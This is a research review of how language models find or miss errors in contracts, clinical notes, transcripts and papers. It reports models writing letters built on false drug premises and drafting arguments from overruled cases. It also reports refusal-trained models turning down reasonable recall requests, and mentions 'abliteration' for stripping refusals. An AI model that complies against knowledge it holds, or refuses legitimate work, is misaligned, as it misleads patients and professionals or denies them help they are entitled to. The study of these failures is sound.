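In *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking*, Wardas (2026) varied how much the models reasoned before judging a clause, to find out why reasoning made detection worse. The models performed worse as they reasoned more, because they became too critical of ambiguous terms. Wardas ruled out poor legal understanding and failure to follow instructions as causes. GPT-4.1 scored best, with an F1 of 0.60 averaged over the classes.

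*ContractEval* (2025) found a similar pattern in a related task, identifying the clauses in CUAD contracts that are relevant to particular legal risks. The models it tested gave less correct answers with thinking mode on.

The German results contrast with Premise Critique Bench, where turning on Qwen3's thinking mode made the models report more flaws without being asked. Extra reasoning may help a model detect flaws when its task is to solve a problem, but lead it to report faults that don't exist when its task is already to find them. This is only a possible explanation, since the studies used different models and materials.

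### Why models miss contract faults

A model might miss a contract fault because it interprets faulty text too generously, processes long documents poorly, fails to connect distant clauses, or lacks legal knowledge. Existing results are evidence against some simple versions of these explanations, but no study has compared them directly.

In ContractScrub, the model misses many errors even though the prompt asks for a list of them. Charity, in the sense of noticing an error and politely leaving it out, is therefore a poor explanation. The German models were not too charitable either, since they interpreted ambiguous terms unfavourably.

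The model could still read charitably before it decides what to report. If a contract has "castings" where it should have "Castings", the intended meaning is obvious, so the model may treat the two words as the same and never notice the error. If so, errors with an obvious correction should be harder to find than errors without one. Chen and colleagues report only the average over the nine categories, so their results can't show whether this is true.

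Their results provide a rare comparison of models before and after further training that included preference training. The researchers briefly trained two Qwen models to change their values, and called the resulting models Snowdon. The training included direct preference optimisation, guided by a written constitution, and a trial of "abliteration", a technique usually used to remove a model's tendency to refuse requests.

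| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Large Snowdon | Qwen3.6-35B | Small Snowdon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContractScrub | 40.9 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 38.5 |
| Tests on long texts | 53.0 | 74.6 | 73.8 | 73.8 |
| Noticing missing facts | 52.7 | 51.1 | 55.7 | 54.8 |
| Rejecting an overruled case | about 81 | about 33 | about 42 | about 40 |

After the further training, the large model's score on ContractScrub, which tests finding contract errors on request, rose by 14.5 points. This is evidence that preference training doesn't necessarily weaken prompted detection, but it doesn't show that preference training helped. The model's score on long texts also rose sharply, and neither score improved in the small pair. Better handling of long documents would explain both patterns, though two pairs of models are too few to be sure.

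The last two rows are closer to unprompted reporting. The test on missing facts gives the model a legal question that omits an essential fact. One question describes a goat that injured two farmhands, without saying who owned the goat or which state's law applies. The model earns credit if it names the missing fact, asks about it or makes its answer depend on it. GPT-5.4, the best model on ContractScrub, scored 51.0 on this test, slightly below the original Qwen3.5-397B. As with the mathematics problems, a model's skill at finding faults on request poorly predicted whether it would raise them in ordinary work.

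In the test on overruled cases, a user tells the model to draft an argument that relies on a court decision that is no longer good law. The model should refuse or explain why the case cannot be used. Chen and colleagues report only the average of this test and the one on missing facts, so the figures in the last row are estimates that assume a simple average. By these estimates, the large model became much more willing to draft the bad argument, even as it became better at finding contract errors. Abliteration may be responsible, because a model that refuses less will also object less to a faulty instruction. The preference training may also have contributed, and these figures aren't enough to separate the two effects.

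Document length may explain the low score of the original Qwen3.5-397B, but it doesn't explain the results as a whole. These are the scores of all 12 models:

| Model | ContractScrub | Tests on long texts | US bar exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 70.0 | 93.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.7 | 75.2 | 94.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6 | 75.0 | 95.9 |
| Thomson, large | 56.3 | 75.3 | 90.8 |
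| Snowdon, large | 55.4 | 74.6 | 88.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 54.8 | 69.4 | 88.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.1 | 70.7 | 90.3 |
| Thomson, small | 44.6 | 74.1 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.9 | 53.0 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 39.6 | 73.8 | 80.1 |
| Snowdon, small | 38.5 | 73.8 | 83.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5 | 67.4 | 77.3 |

Qwen3.6-35B scored higher than GPT-5.4 on long texts but found far fewer contract errors. Overall, the correlation between ContractScrub and long-text scores is about 0.36. However, most of the long-text scores are close together, so they could not predict ContractScrub scores well even if length mattered.

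ContractScrub scores have a correlation of about 0.91 with scores on the bar exam questions. This probably reflects how capable each model is in general rather than how much law it knows, because finding the errors in ContractScrub requires little law. For example, whether "Castings" needs a capital depends on the contract's own definitions. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered almost 96% of the exam questions correctly and still missed about 40% of the items in an average ContractScrub category.

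Legal knowledge matters more when a clause conflicts with the law than when its wording is faulty. Wardas and Matthes (2025), in *LLMs for Legal Subsumption in German Employment Contracts*, gave models legal material along with the clauses. Examination guidelines clearly raised recall for void clauses, while the full text of the legal sources helped only moderately. In CLAUSE, models rarely identified the law that a faulty clause contradicted, and even the best did so less than 14% of the time.

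Weak cross-referencing is a plausible explanation for faults like the "13 days", but it has the least direct evidence. *ContraVis* (2026), which describes a contradiction-review tool, warns that models may do worse when a contradiction depends on distant sections of a long agreement. The concern is reasonable, but the effect has not been measured. Almost every error in ContractScrub requires the model to compare different parts of the contract, so the overall score doesn't isolate this skill. Recall broken down by the distance between those parts would be more informative. If distance is the difficulty, models should find a wrong cross-reference to the next clause more easily than one to a schedule 60 pages later.

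An experimenter could separate the four explanations with different versions of the supply contract:

| Explanation | Change to the contract or prompt | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Delete clause 3, so that only one clause supports 30 days | The model flags the "13 days" more often |
| Document length | Add 50 pages of sound clauses after clause 5 | The model flags it less often |
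| Weak cross-referencing | Keep the added pages, but move clauses 3 and 4 to the end | The model flags it less often still |
| Lack of legal knowledge | Add a guide to the relevant law | The model finds more void clauses, but flags the "13 days" no more often |

The test for charity is to remove clause 3. The contract then contains fewer clues that 13 is wrong, so a model that has trouble detecting the clash should flag it less often. But the correction is also less obvious, which gives a model that had been quietly choosing 30 more reason to mention the doubt. The experimenter would need to ask an ordinary question, not request a list of errors.

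Each version also needs a corrected copy to test for false alarms. These copies should include real exceptions that look like contradictions, such as a general 30-day period with a shorter one for urgent orders. According to the evaluation of ContraVis, the tool needed to distinguish contradictions from legal exceptions more clearly.

Inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones lawyers make by accident. According to *ContraVis*, no public benchmark covers naturally occurring contradictions across whole contracts. The errors that ContractScrub's lawyers recorded before inserting their own would be a good starting point for such a benchmark.

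## Medical notes and scientific papers

Medical notes can contain the same kinds of fault as contracts, but a doctor or nurse may act on them within minutes. This invented note has three:

> **Mr Hale, aged 58.** Seen today for a chest infection. Takes metfromin 500 mg twice a day for diabetes. No known drug allergies. Rash and swollen face after penicillin in 2019. Her next antenatal appointment is on 12 May.

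"Metfromin" is a typo for metformin, a common diabetes drug, and nearly any reader can correct it. The last sentence evidently comes from another patient's record. It is harmless by itself, but it suggests that other lines may have come from that record too.

The contradiction over allergies is the most dangerous fault. Most patients have no penicillin allergy, so a model that relied on what notes usually contain might summarise this one as "no known drug allergies". The noisy-channel formula gives the probability of each reading, but a doctor also has to consider how much harm a wrong reading could do. Penicillin could kill a patient who is allergic to it, while a different antibiotic would usually do little harm. A summary should therefore mention the rash even if it was probably the other patient who had it.

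### Typos that change medical advice

A model may work out every word of a misspelt message and still answer it differently from a correctly spelt one. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered patients' messages without changing the medical facts and compared the models' advice. They used 61 fictional cancer cases, each with a question from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model.

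The researchers altered the messages in nine ways. For typos, a program inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions, which damages about one in seven five-letter words. One altered message contained "the pastV feWw days". For spacing, the program added spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of positions. Other versions changed the capitalization, the punctuation, or the patient's sex or tone, for example by adding "Oh god" or "I think".

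A small Llama model then extracted whether each reply said the patient should manage the problem at home, whether it said they should see a clinician, and whether it said they needed some other clinical resource. Models' advice can change when the same message is sent again, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which this happened. The table shows the remaining rate of change in advice about managing at home, in percentage points. The last column covers only switches to home care that conflicted with a clinician's answer.

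| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly switched to home care |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces and line breaks | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.9 |

Stray letters and line breaks also changed the models' advice, even though they carry no information about the illness, unlike a patient's tone, which can indicate how the patient feels and which a doctor might reasonably consider. Typos mostly made the advice less stable. They did not significantly raise the overall rate at which the models switched to recommending home care, but they did increase wrong switches. With extra spacing, the models also made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones.

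Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Some alterations must have corrected bad advice while others made good advice wrong. In a second experiment, in which the models diagnosed 1,333 cases from medical exams and dermatology, accuracy fell. Typos lowered it by 6.5% to 7.5%, depending on whether the model received a written case or took part in a simulated conversation.

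The typos were cruder than most real ones. Zhao and colleagues found that arbitrary errors did more damage than realistic ones, so ordinary typing mistakes might change medical advice less than these results suggest. The spacing results are also uncertain because, in the web version of the paper, the example of added spacing contains the word "male" twice, although the patient is a woman. This may be a typesetting mistake, but if such words were in the test messages, the models were also responding to a contradiction about the patient's sex.

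Gourabathina and colleagues did not give the altered messages to doctors, who may also treat a badly typed message differently. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) was designed to compare doctors with models, using changes of gender, style and format. Gourabathina and colleagues also did not count how often a model remarked on the damage. Their study shows that a reply can look like a successful silent repair and still differ from the reply to the same message typed cleanly.

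### Invented tests and diseases

A typo can also produce a term that does not exist, which a model then has to distinguish from a real but unfamiliar one. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, using 300 fictional cases that doctors had checked. Each contained one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. Examples in HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* include a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign".

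The six models treated the invented detail as real and elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of cases. A one-line caution in the prompt lowered the average from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o, the best of the six, improved from 53% to 23%. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, did not help.

The caution evidently led models either to act on uncertainty that they would otherwise have ignored or to check for problems. But every case contained an invented detail, so the experiment could not measure how often a cautioned model would flag a real test as suspect. A model that flagged every unfamiliar term would have got a perfect score, but it would have been tiresome to use in a hospital, where rare tests and new drugs are common.

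*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such experiments, classes this one as unlike real use because it relies on intentional misrepresentation. Doctors do not normally invent blood tests, but dictation software sometimes mistranscribes their notes, and the resulting term can be as unreal as "serum neurostatin".

The problem may persist in newer models. Respan, a software vendor, summarises a 2026 retest in which GPT-5 elaborated on the invented detail 65% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. This is a second-hand account of a single comparison. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, which describes later work by the same group, the researcher Eyal Klang says that a model can repeat a made-up recommendation from a discharge note as though it were standard care. He thinks these models' responses depend more on how a claim is written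 than on whether it is correct. The textbook result in *Pushback in a Haystack* is consistent with this.

A count of elaborations also treats them all as equally serious, which Allaf and Ozcan (2026) object to in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*. They tested five models on 100 orthodontic questions, 45 of which named something that does not exist, and sorted the errors by what a clinician who believed them would do. An invented reference wastes a clinician's time, while an invented treatment protocol could harm a patient.

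### Illogical requests about familiar drugs

When a model elaborates on "serum neurostatin", it may not know that the test is fictional. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, removed most of that doubt by using drugs the models knew well. Many drugs have both a generic name and a brand name, such as acetaminophen and Tylenol. Earlier work by the group had found that the models could match such names almost perfectly.

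The researchers chose 50 drugs, from very common to fairly rare. For each, they told the model that the brand-name version had new side effects and asked for a letter advising people to take the generic version instead. The request makes little sense, because the two contain the same active ingredient. A patient could easily make such a request by confusing two names or not knowing that they refer to the same drug.

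GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter all 50 times. The researchers then added two hints to the prompt. One gave the model permission to refuse, and the other reminded it to recall how the brand and generic names were related. The table shows how many of the 50 requests each model rejected:

| Model | No hints | Both hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 31 |
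| Llama 3 70B | 21 | 46 |

With permission alone, GPT-4 rejected 32 requests and GPT-4o rejected 31. The permission contained no facts about drugs, so in those cases the models must already have had the knowledge they needed. This is stronger evidence than anything in the experiment with invented tests that models comply with requests they have the knowledge to reject. With both hints, the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, rejected 33 requests without explaining what was wrong, up from one. This change is less useful, because a patient who receives only a refusal is still confused about the drug.

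Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 examples of good refusals. They obtained the refusals by giving larger models both hints, then paired each refusal with the original request without the hints, so the trained models learned to object without a reminder. On 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training examples, GPT-4o-mini's rejections rose from 12 to 100, and 79 of them gave the correct reason. Llama's rejections rose from 30 to 99, and the number giving the correct reason rose from 0 to 70. The improvement also carried over to requests about singers, writers and places with two names.

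The trained models refused some reasonable requests, a drawback of the training that the paper plays down. The researchers wrote 20 such requests, including ten based on real drug recalls, to test whether the models would still help. The trained GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama with 12. The paper says that the training did not lead to over-rejection, because the models explained their refusals and suggested that the requests might be unrealistic. But someone who needed to announce a genuine recall would still not get the letter they asked for. Because the test used only 20 requests, the true refusal rate could be considerably higher or lower.

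A flat refusal is not always the best response to the original requests either. Brand and generic versions of a drug can differ in their inactive ingredients, and contamination at a factory can affect only one of them. A good reply would explain that the active ingredient is the same and ask where the warning came from.

The paper attributes the habit to a tension created by instruction tuning and preference training, which reward models for doing what users ask. It did not test any base models, so this remains a hypothesis. Retraining a small model on 300 example answers did reverse the habit, which supports the idea that example answers affect whether a model objects, regardless of what raters later prefer.

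### Finding errors in clinical notes

Hospitals could also ask a model to look for mistakes. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and Fu, 2024) tests how well models do this on 3,848 clinical texts, including 488 notes from three American hospital systems that had never been given to a language model. The errors concern diagnosis, patient management, treatment, drugs, or the organism that caused an infection.

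The test requires a model to detect whether the note contains an error, identify the sentence that contains it, and write a correction. Some notes are correct, so a model that flags every note as wrong will do badly at the first step. Measuring the steps separately also shows whether a model can identify an error or only detect that there is one.

Ben Abacha and colleagues asked two doctors and several models, including o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to find and correct errors in medical notes. The models did well, but not as well as the doctors. As in ContractScrub, the prompt asks for errors, so the models probably did not notice the errors they failed to report.

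MEDEC is still used in *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, but it covers only part of what a hospital needs. *MEDIC* (2024), which also uses MEDEC, points out that each note contains at most one error. Mr Hale's note has three, so a reviewer that stopped after finding the typo would miss the allergy. MEDEC cannot test for this because its notes never contain a second error.

The five categories also concern medical facts, so a model can find many of the errors by checking the note against medical knowledge. For example, a diagnosis looks wrong if the note describes the classic signs of a different disease. The antenatal appointment is a different kind of error, because the sentence is medically sound and would be correct in another patient's record. None of the five categories covers misplaced text like this.

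*MedErrBench* (2026) criticises the field for relying too heavily on MEDEC, which has notes in only one language and leaves out many types of error. MedErrBench has 2,506 texts in English, Chinese and Arabic, according to *MedGuards* (2026), which uses both tests to evaluate a system of several cooperating models. Testing a wider range of errors is useful because a model that is good at spotting a wrong drug may be poor at spotting a sentence about the wrong person.

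### Correcting transcripts of medical conversations

Many errors enter a medical record when software transcribes speech, and a language model can repair some of them before anyone reads the text. Adedeji, Sanni and colleagues (2025), in *The Multicultural Medical Assistant*, tested such repairs on 191 simulated consultations from Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used six transcription systems and three language models. Their main measure was the word error rate:

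> word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

A rate of 0.10 means about ten errors for every 100 spoken words.

When Nvidia's Canary-1B transcribed the consultations, between 68% and 79% of the wrong medical terms it wrote differed from the right one by fewer than five characters. Gemini 1.5 Pro corrected 67% of these small errors in the Nigerian consultations, 64% in the British ones and 67% in the American ones. It was good at fixing misspellings, such as "fexifenadine" for "fexofenadine", but did less well when the transcription software had written a different real term, such as "warfarin" for "metformin".

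A human reader can see that a misspelt drug name is wrong, but a transcript that wrongly lists warfarin, which prevents blood clots, for Mr Hale looks normal, as "13 days" does in the supply contract. The error rate doesn't measure how dangerous a mistake is. If the software writes "ampicillin" for "amoxicillin", a different antibiotic, the measure for medical terms counts one error, the same as for a harmless change.

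Correction also introduced errors. In the Nigerian consultations, it reduced wrongly substituted medication names by 44 but increased added ones by 12. It also added ten terms about substance use and six measurements that nobody had spoken. These are net changes, so the model may have inserted more terms than the figures show while removing others. An added drug is more serious than a typo, because a doctor who later reads the record may believe the patient takes it.

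Whether correction helped depended on the quality of the original transcript:

| Consultations | Canary-1B, before → after | Gemini 1.5 Pro, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.241 → 0.210 | 0.102 → 0.129 |
| United Kingdom | 0.207 → 0.153 | 0.093 → 0.104 |
| United States | 0.149 → 0.098 | 0.062 → 0.098 |

Gemini's corrections improved the poor transcripts but worsened its own, which were already good. The paper's example prompt contained an instruction to find and correct transcription errors but no information about how reliable the transcript was. On the noisy-channel account, a model that corrects every transcript as if it had the same number of errors will change too much in a good one.

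Adedeji and colleagues suggest that combining systems with different strengths may work better than having a model correct itself. Consistent with this, Gemini's corrections slightly improved transcripts from another system, Soniox, in two of the three countries. The researchers evaluated the corrected text but did not measure whether a doctor could tell which words the model had changed. For Mr Hale's doctor, a mark on a doubtful drug name might be more useful than a slightly lower error rate.

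### Research papers with broken reasoning

Peer reviewers have to decide whether a paper's conclusions follow from its results, and some now use language models to write their reviews. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tested whether deliberately breaking a paper's reasoning changes the reviews that models write.

They treated a paper as a chain in which a method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support the main findings. GPT-4o-mini extracted this chain from 133 published papers on AI and language processing, then damaged one link at a time. These are shortened examples:

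| Damaged part | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A speech model beats text-only models and earlier speech models | It beats all existing models |
| Conclusion | A training method raises accuracy by 5% | It also produced "an even greater improvement of 7%" |
| Result | ChatGPT's consistency score is 0.907 | The score is 0.807 |

The researchers made 391 papers with damaged reasoning and, for comparison, 540 versions with harmless changes, such as British spelling, small language errors or tables moved to the end. If automatic reviewers follow the reasoning, the damaged papers should receive lower scores, fewer positive comments and more discussion of whether the work is sound. The harmless changes should have little effect.

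The reviewers included general models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, models trained on real reviews, and a system in which several model agents discuss the paper. None of them reacted significantly more to damaged reasoning than to harmless changes on any of the three measures. To check that the method could detect a good reviewer, Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial one that always mentioned the damage and lowered the paper's score. Its reactions to the two kinds of change differed by 1.70 times the normal variation, compared with 0.13 for the best real system.

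That normal variation was large. When the same system reviewed a paper before and after a harmless change, only 27% to 57% of the distinct points appeared in both reviews, depending on the system. These random differences could hide the effect of a reviewer catching a few of the damaged papers. The method also measures average changes and does not check whether a review mentions the particular flaw. The result is therefore evidence against reliable detection, but it does not rule out that some reviews identified a flaw.

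Some of the damage was subtle too. Three researchers checked a sample with the edits highlighted and judged that 90.2% of the edits made the paper less sound, but they agreed only weakly on this point. The study did not test human reviewers on unmarked papers, and a busy person might also miss one overstated sentence.

Tests on real errors have given more favourable results. Dycke and Gurevych discuss a 2025 benchmark by Zhang and Abernethy that uses retracted papers and takes the errors their authors admitted as the correct answers. GPT-4o-mini found around 40% of these errors. Son and colleagues also used retracted papers but concluded that models fail to spot obvious errors.

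Dycke and Gurevych think the 40% depends on the kind of error. A model can recognise a misprint in the softmax formula, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, because it has seen the correct formula thousands of times. But it has to compare two parts of a new text to notice that a paper's table no longer supports its conclusion. The "13 days" and the contradiction in Mr Hale's note are both errors of this second kind. However, the retracted papers contain real errors and the damaged ones contain artificial errors, which could also have affected the results.

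### What asking changed

A warning or a direct request prevents some of these failures but not others. A general caution removed 57% of GPT-4o's failures on invented details (from 53% to 23%), and general permission to refuse removed 62% of its failures on drug names. In those cases, the model could object but did not when given an ordinary request.

More is known about the remaining failures with drug names than with invented tests. Reminding the model of the relevant fact about a drug raised the removed share to 94%, so the model had the knowledge and was not applying it. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, such a reminder requires someone to guess in advance which fact the user has got wrong. With invented tests, the model has no comparable fact to recall. Never having seen a test is weaker evidence of a mistake than knowing that two names mean the same drug, because the test might be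 new.

The failures on MEDEC and in the paper reviews look more like failures to notice errors. A model asked to write a review has no obvious reason to leave out a flaw it has found, since a reviewer's job is to criticise. It may have focused on other matters, such as novelty or presentation, because nobody told it to check whether each conclusion followed from the results. *Critical or Compliant?* found that more specific requests helped, and an instruction to compare every conclusion with its table might help automatic reviewers. However, Dycke and Gurevych found that adding a conference's review guidelines did not generally help.

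None of these medical studies used a contradiction inside a patient's record to repeat Premise Critique Bench's comparison of prompted and unprompted detection. A hospital could do this with Mr Hale's note by asking a model for a suitable antibiotic in one conversation and for a list of errors in another. If the model recommends penicillin in the first and points out the allergy in the second, it can find the error but will not mention it to a doctor who only asks for an antibiotic.

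## Ways to get faults reported

Mr Hale's doctor could write, "Suggest an antibiotic, and tell me about anything in this note that looks wrong." This takes almost no effort and has the most evidence of any remedy, since all 15 models in Premise Critique Bench reported more flaws when told to check. But asking doesn't help when the model can't detect the fault, and it can lead the model to object to sound text.

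### Asking for faults

The wording of the request affects both problems. In *Leveraging What's Overfixed*, Park, Do and Lee (2025) changed a grammar-correction prompt to tell GPT-3.5 to "find as many errors as you can", and removed an instruction to leave the sentence structure alone where possible. On two standard tests, recall rose by 3 to 4 percentage points, but precision fell by 4 to 5.

They then trained a small second model to undo GPT-3.5's unnecessary changes. Its input was each original sentence together with GPT-3.5's version. It was trained on two target answers, a human annotator's correction and the original sentence with only those GPT-3.5 changes that matched the annotator's. On a further test, this raised precision from 51.9% to 78.0%, while recall fell only from 69.4% to 67.8%. Contract reviewers could try the same arrangement, with one model listing possible faults freely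 and another rejecting the weak ones. They would first need many contracts that lawyers had already corrected, and the result for grammar might not carry over.

Some people who run the same prompt many times end it by asking the model to report anything unclear in a separate section, which keeps these comments out of the main answer. Contract software, for example, could have a field for "problems in the source text" beside the one for "payment period". The closest equivalent to have been tested is Yang and Wang's "flawed" status, which helped most of their models reject impossible problems but led to some loss of accuracy on valid ones.

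### What false alarms cost

Suppose a set of contracts has 1,000 clauses, of which 20 are faulty. A model finds 90% of the faulty clauses and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It therefore flags 18 faulty clauses and 98 sound ones:

> precision = 18 / (18 + 98) ≈ 16%

The same model would look much better on a test with more faults:

| Faulty clauses in 1,000 | True flags | False flags | Precision |
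|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 99.8 | 2% |

A benchmark with many planted faults can thus make a reviewer seem far more precise than it will be on real contracts.

A list with 16% precision may still be useful. A lawyer who reads the 116 flagged clauses will see 18 of the 20 faults without reading the other 884 clauses. But if the model rewrites every clause it flags, it will change 98 sound ones, and any of those changes could alter an obligation. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026) therefore judges a contract-review assistant by the relevant passages it finds and the unnecessary text it gives a person to read.

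People can miss errors, while models can flag text that is correct. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in Chinese financial documents. Across three groups of errors, GPT-4o had a recall of 52% to 79% and a precision of 28% to 43%, while human reviewers had a recall of 44% to 61% and a precision of 83% to 85%. In one false alarm, GPT-4o flagged the year in a reference to a first-quarter report for 2025 as an impossible date. A competent reader can dismiss that quickly, so a model's long list of reported errors is more practical when such a reader will check it.

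### Needless changes to clean text

*CLFEC* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that correct text directly, using Chinese professional writing on current affairs, finance, law and medicine. Some paragraphs contained language errors, some factual errors, some both and some neither.

The models corrected these paragraphs in several ways. One was a simple prompt. Another used two rounds, the first for language and the second for facts, and a third handled both in one round. In the last, the model acted as an agent, which listed the points to check and then worked through them. All except the simple prompt included a search for evidence. The table shows how many edits three of the models made per 10,000 characters of error-free text, where the right number is zero:

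| Model | Simple prompt | Two rounds | One round | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46 | 115 | 109 | 39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 33 | 52 | 43 | 15 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 95 | 96 | 87 |

With the simple prompt, DeepSeek made 68 edits per 10,000 characters in paragraphs with both kinds of error, and about two-thirds as many in clean text. The models often justified needless changes by calling the new wording "more formal" or "more standard".

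Precision also fell as errors became rarer. When GLM-4.7 corrected everything in one round, its precision was 72% on paragraphs with both kinds of error, 64% on those with only language errors, and 53% on paragraphs with only factual errors, which contained the fewest errors. Kai and colleagues attribute the decline to the lower error density, though factual errors may also be harder to correct.

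Published text has even fewer errors. Kai and colleagues ran three commercial proofreading products on two million characters of professional text, mostly from government websites. Human checkers confirmed an average of about 4 errors per 10,000 characters, compared with about 49 in the test paragraphs. At GLM-4.7's best rate of 15 needless edits per 10,000 characters, a system that corrected all 4 real errors would still have a precision of about 21%. Precision should be higher on drafts, which contain more errors than published text.

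### Finding first and repairing later

One way to prevent needless changes is to separate detection from repair. The model first lists the faults in the original text. A person accepts or rejects each one, and the model repairs only the accepted ones. Wardas recommends separating the two tasks in contract review, partly because different models are good at each.

The two-round system in the Chinese study instead corrected the text twice, so its second round worked on text that the first had already changed. Correction can also hide a deeper fault. In one medical example, a diagnosis was both wrong and misspelt. Models often corrected the spelling to "urethritis" without noticing that the symptoms pointed to vaginitis. If they had listed the misspelling and left it in place, a doctor would at least have had a reason to look at the diagnosis.

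Each item on the list should quote the suspect words exactly, so that software can search for them in the original. This would catch a model that corrects clause 2 of the supply contract while copying it and so quotes the payment period as "30 days". Similarly, the agent software in the Chinese study accepted an edit only if the quoted words appeared exactly once in the text. Otherwise, it returned a description of the problem so that the model could try again.

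The agent made fewer needless edits than the simple prompt with DeepSeek and GLM, but more than twice as many with Qwen. Kai and colleagues credit listing tasks first, but they did not test that step and the quotation check separately, so the contribution of each is unknown.

An exact quotation proves that the words are in the document, but not that they are wrong. Showing a contradiction takes at least two quotations, such as the "13 days" in clause 2 and the "30-day payment period" in clause 4. An omitted clause cannot be quoted, so the model should be free to describe what is missing.

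### One kind of error at a time

In *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents* (2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues tested whether dividing the search for errors helps. They planted 7,306 errors of 25 kinds in 488 Chinese national standards, which are long technical documents that must follow strict rules about structure, definitions and the use of words such as "shall" and "may".

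The GB/T-Reviewer system first has a model check the whole document for every kind of error. It then makes further requests, each covering one group of errors or one high-risk type, and uses simple programs to check features such as section numbers and references. Finally, it merges the results and removes duplicates. An error counts as found only if the system correctly identifies its section and type.

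| Reviewer | Recall with one request | Recall with GB/T-Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29% | 57% |

Human reviewers found 83%. The improvement is large, but with narrow searches alone and no whole-document search, GPT-5.5's recall fell to about 42%, worse than with a single request. A model given only clause 2 of the supply contract would likewise have no evidence against the 13 days. The prompt should therefore include the whole contract even when it asks about one clause, as in "Compare every time limit in clause 2 with the rest of the contract."

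GB/T-Reviewer may also have raised a great many false alarms. Wang and colleagues do not report precision. Their summary score multiplies each document's result by this factor, where F is the number of false or misclassified flags:

> 1 − 0.15 × F / (F + 100)

Even an unlimited number of false flags would therefore lower the score by no more than 15%. The rest of the formula gives a rough estimate of F. With a recall of 0.73, GPT-5.5 should score about 0.56 before this penalty. Its actual score was 0.51, about 9% lower, which implies roughly 145 false or misclassified flags per document and about 11 correct ones, which would be a precision of 7%. The same calculation gives an F of about 55 for the human reviewers, which seems too high, so the published figures may not follow the formula exactly.

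Another cost is the number of requests. *ContractScrub*, which also asks about one category at a time, needs nine requests for each contract.

### Repeated passes

A simpler way to use more requests is to repeat the same one. Suppose 40 of 1,000 clauses are faulty and the first pass finds 75% of them, missing 10. If a second pass still has a 75% chance of finding each of those 10, it leaves 2.5 on average.

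That calculation requires the misses in the two passes to be independent, and passes by the same model are unlikely to be. A fault that the model read past once will probably be difficult the second time too. Three invented cases all give 75% recall on the first pass:

| How the model finds the 40 faults | Missed after one pass | Missed after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| It has a 75% chance of finding each | 10 | 2.5 |
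| It always finds 20 and has a 50% chance with each of the others | 10 | 5 |
| It always finds 30 and never finds the others | 10 | 10 |

A second pass also adds false alarms. If the model wrongly flags 10% of the 960 sound clauses in each pass, one pass gives 96 false flags and two independent passes together give about 182. Keeping only the clauses that both passes flag would reduce the false flags to about 10, but also the faults found from 30 to 22.5.

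Repeated passes produce different lists, as Dycke and Gurevych found with automatic reviewers, but the new points may not be new faults. Using a different model or asking about a different kind of error is more likely to reveal what the first pass missed.

### Surprisal and formal rules

Software could also flag words with high surprisal instead of asking the model to find faults. Surprisal depends only on earlier text, so the "13" in clause 2 might not have high surprisal unless clauses 3 and 4 came first. The software could move those clauses to the front and measure again. If the probability of "13" fell from 2% to 0.1%, its surprisal would rise from 3.9 to 6.9 nats. These probabilities are invented, and no known study has tested the method on contracts.

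This method might catch the parking sentence and the stray misconduct exception, because both are unexpected where they appear. It would also flag deliberately negotiated terms and unusual names. It needs access to the model's probabilities, because Cetoli's results suggest that the model's remarks are a poor substitute.

Some faults break a rule that a program can check exactly. Khoja, Kölbl and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts*, built a tool called ContractCheck for agreements to buy a company's shares. One of their examples has these time limits:

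- The sale closes on day 28, and the buyer has 14 days to make a warranty claim, until day 42.
- The seller then has 28 days to put the problem right, until day 70.
- If the seller fails, it has another 14 days to pay damages, until day 84.
- A separate clause ends all warranty claims 42 days after closing, on day 70.

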